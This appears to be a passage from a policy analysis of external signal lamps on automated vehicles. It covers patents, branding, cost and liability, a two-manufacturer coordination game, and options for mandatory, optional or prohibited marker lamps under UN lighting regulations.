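A manufacturer might oppose a common signal because it has patented its own. Tran and colleagues searched the public material of 47 companies and identified seven relevant patents. Google filed the earliest in 2013, for a system that detects pedestrians, determines what to do and notifies them. General Motors has a patent for responding to people who deliberately obstruct the vehicle. The responses range from lights and sounds to driving another way or notifying the authorities. Tran and colleagues think companies use such patents to secure their legal position across many possible designs, most of which they have never deployed.

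A standard for yielding signals could be covered by patents as broad as Google's, and regulators would then want a promise that other manufacturers could get a licence. A lamp that only shows whether a person or the vehicle is driving is much less likely to have this problem. Patents may have contributed to the lack of a standard, but there is little evidence for this, and the UN record doesn't show that a patent has delayed the drafts.

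The evidence on branding is better because some companies openly use the outside of their vehicles for promotion. Kiwibot, which makes delivery robots, bought an advertising start-up and explored turning the robots into mobile billboards. Sony and Honda proposed a "media bar" for the front of a car. China's blue driver-assistance lights suggest that the same motive affects ordinary cars. A company that wants distinctive lights has a reason to resist a uniform shape, but it could accept a rule that fixes only their colour and meaning.

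Cost does little to explain the lack of a standard for simple lamps. Of the 70 concepts Dey and colleagues collected, manufacturers could have built 64% with widely available technology such as light strips. Cost matters more for projectors and large displays, and for any signal that a later regulation might force a company to replace.

Liability could lead a manufacturer either to avoid displays or to want them. If a car shows "I am stopping" and then hits someone, the display is evidence against the manufacturer, which may therefore prefer not to signal what the car will do. De Winter and Dodou point out that a manufacturer may also value a display for transparency and legal accountability. A recognised standard might make that easier, because the company could show that its signal met the rules. Tran and colleagues find that research largely ignores liability, so nobody knows which consideration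 matters more to manufacturers.

### A game with two manufacturers

Even manufacturers who would benefit from a common signal may fail to adopt one. Suppose two manufacturers, A and B, each have their own design. Each can fit A's design, B's design or nothing. If both fit the same design, pedestrians learn it quickly, which is worth 3 to the maker whose design it is and 2 to the other, which has to change its plans. Fitting a signal that the other maker doesn't share is worth 0, because the maker has paid for a signal that few people learn. Fitting nothing is worth 1. These numbers are invented, but their order is plausible.

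In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B fits A's design | B fits B's design | B fits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fits A's design | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A fits B's design | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| A fits nothing | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

An outcome is stable if neither maker can do better by changing only its own choice. Three outcomes are stable: both makers fit A's design, both fit B's design, or neither fits a signal. If both fit A's design, A would drop from 3 to 1 by removing it, and B would drop from 2 to 1. The same reasoning applies to B's design. If neither fits a signal, a maker that adds one on its own drops from 1 to 0, so both leave their cars as they are. Each then receives 1, although either shared design would give each at least 2.

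Each maker's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose B thinks A will fit A's design with probability *q* and will otherwise fit nothing. B expects 2*q* from fitting the same design and 1 from fitting nothing, so it joins in only if *q* is above 1/2. A is easier to persuade because it expects 3 times the probability that B will join, so that probability only has to be above 1/3.

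Suppose a regulator makes A's design the optional standard and forbids B's. The makers no longer have to argue over which design to use, and each may become more confident that the other will adopt A's. But the payoffs from using A's design and from fitting nothing do not change, so "no signal" is still stable if each maker expects the other to wait. A mandatory standard removes that outcome by requiring both makers to fit the signal.

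The result changes if a signal is useful even when only one maker has it. Suppose a lone standard lamp were worth 1.5 because it showed police that the car was driving itself, so owners would not have to explain why they were watching a film. One maker would then fit it without waiting for the other, and the second would follow to get 2 instead of 1. Mercedes's decision to fit turquoise lamps on its own suggests that a status lamp can be useful in this way. The original numbers fit a yielding signal better, because pedestrians who seldom see it have little chance to learn what it means.

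Robotaxi companies don't fit the game well. Waymo and Zoox have their own signals, so they evidently value an unshared signal more than none. Their fleets meet the same residents every day, and some of their displays are for passengers. The payoffs also leave out pedestrians. If displays turned out to cause more crashes than they prevented, "no signal" would be best for everyone.

### Waiting or agreeing on a minimum

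A standard adopted now could fix the wrong design for decades, which is a good reason to wait. Standardising the flashing brake lamp after the first San Francisco taxi experiment, for example, would have meant requiring a more complicated lamp than the later trial supported. People may also need less reassurance once automated vehicles are familiar.

While regulators wait, manufacturers keep introducing their own signals, as they did with the blue lights in China. The longer this continues, the more signals the public may have to unlearn if a standard is later agreed.

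To limit both risks, Tran and colleagues propose that regulators fix a small common minimum and leave everything above it open. For the lamps that show automated driving, the minimum might set the permitted colours, brightness, flashing or steady patterns, positions, and conditions for switching on. Manufacturers could add extensions for particular places, such as shared spaces or logistics yards, or for particular people, such as those who cannot see a light. Tran and colleagues compare this with indicators, whose styling varies within fixed rules.

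They also draw on the history of pedestrian crossing signals that help blind people by making a sound or vibrating. When these signals were new, even the main organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about whether they were necessary. The argument later moved to which crossings should have them, for whom, and in what form. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a city can install such signals on its own, while a common signal on cars needs many competing companies to make the same choice.

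The proposal is sound as long as the extensions cannot contradict the minimum. If steady turquoise means that a vehicle is driving itself, no manufacturer should be free to use it to mean that the vehicle is not going to stop. The minimum therefore has to describe a lamp and also reserve certain colours and patterns for one meaning each.

It could also include conditional rules. A regulator could say that any vehicle with a yielding signal may light it only while braking to a stop and must then complete the stop. The regulator would not have to require such signals, or even approve of them. Manufacturers could go on testing different designs, and pedestrians would have some protection from the most dangerous mistakes. Tran and colleagues want the common core to cover intention as well as automation.

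### Mandatory, optional or prohibited

A regulator can require the marker lamp, allow it or forbid it.

| | Mandatory | Optional | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lit lamp means | The system is driving | The system is driving, if the rules also prevent misuse | Nothing reliable |
| What a dark lamp means | A person is driving, the lamp is broken, or the vehicle is older than the rule | Very little | Nothing |
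| "No signal" in the two-maker game | Impossible | Still stable | Compulsory |
| If the lamp proves harmful | Every new automated vehicle has one | Fewer vehicles have one, and makers can stop fitting it | No harm done |
| If the lamp proves useful | Benefits arrive soonest | Benefits depend on how many makers fit it | Nobody benefits or learns from its use |

Whether lamps should be mandatory or optional depends mainly on whether anyone needs to draw a conclusion from the absence of a lit lamp. If a police officer sees a driver asleep in a car with its lamp lit, she needs to know only that the lamp is genuine. An optional lamp is enough for this if the law bars other cars from having one, as China's draft would. If she sees no lit lamp, she can conclude that the driver is breaking the law only if every automated vehicle must have one.

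The lamp has little proven effect on safety, so the evidence does not yet justify making it compulsory. An optional lamp with a reserved colour is easier to defend, because regulators could observe it in use and the reserved colour would prevent the confusion that the blue lights caused. Regulators would have to collect data on how police and other road users respond, or they would know no more when they next consider making the lamp compulsory.

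Alongside the marker-lamp talks, another UN group has been simplifying the general lighting regulations. UNECE reports that in April 2026 the group agreed a compromise text that would prohibit additional lamps unless they comply with national requirements. Driving Vision News (2025) notes that OICA, the carmakers' association, had proposed several exceptions. The group has put off submitting the official version until April 2027. Such a ban would stop decorative lights from spreading, but it would also stop manufacturers from trying a new signal on the road if national rules don't cover it.

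Letting each country set its own rule on the lamps creates a problem at the border. Under changes the chair proposed to GTB's draft in August, the lamps would come on whenever the system is driving, except in countries that do not allow them. Under another proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they would come on automatically only in countries that require them, so they could stay off in countries that merely allow them. Under either rule, a car driving itself from a country that requires the lamps into one that forbids them would have to switch them off as it crossed, and drivers behind it could easily think a person had just taken over.
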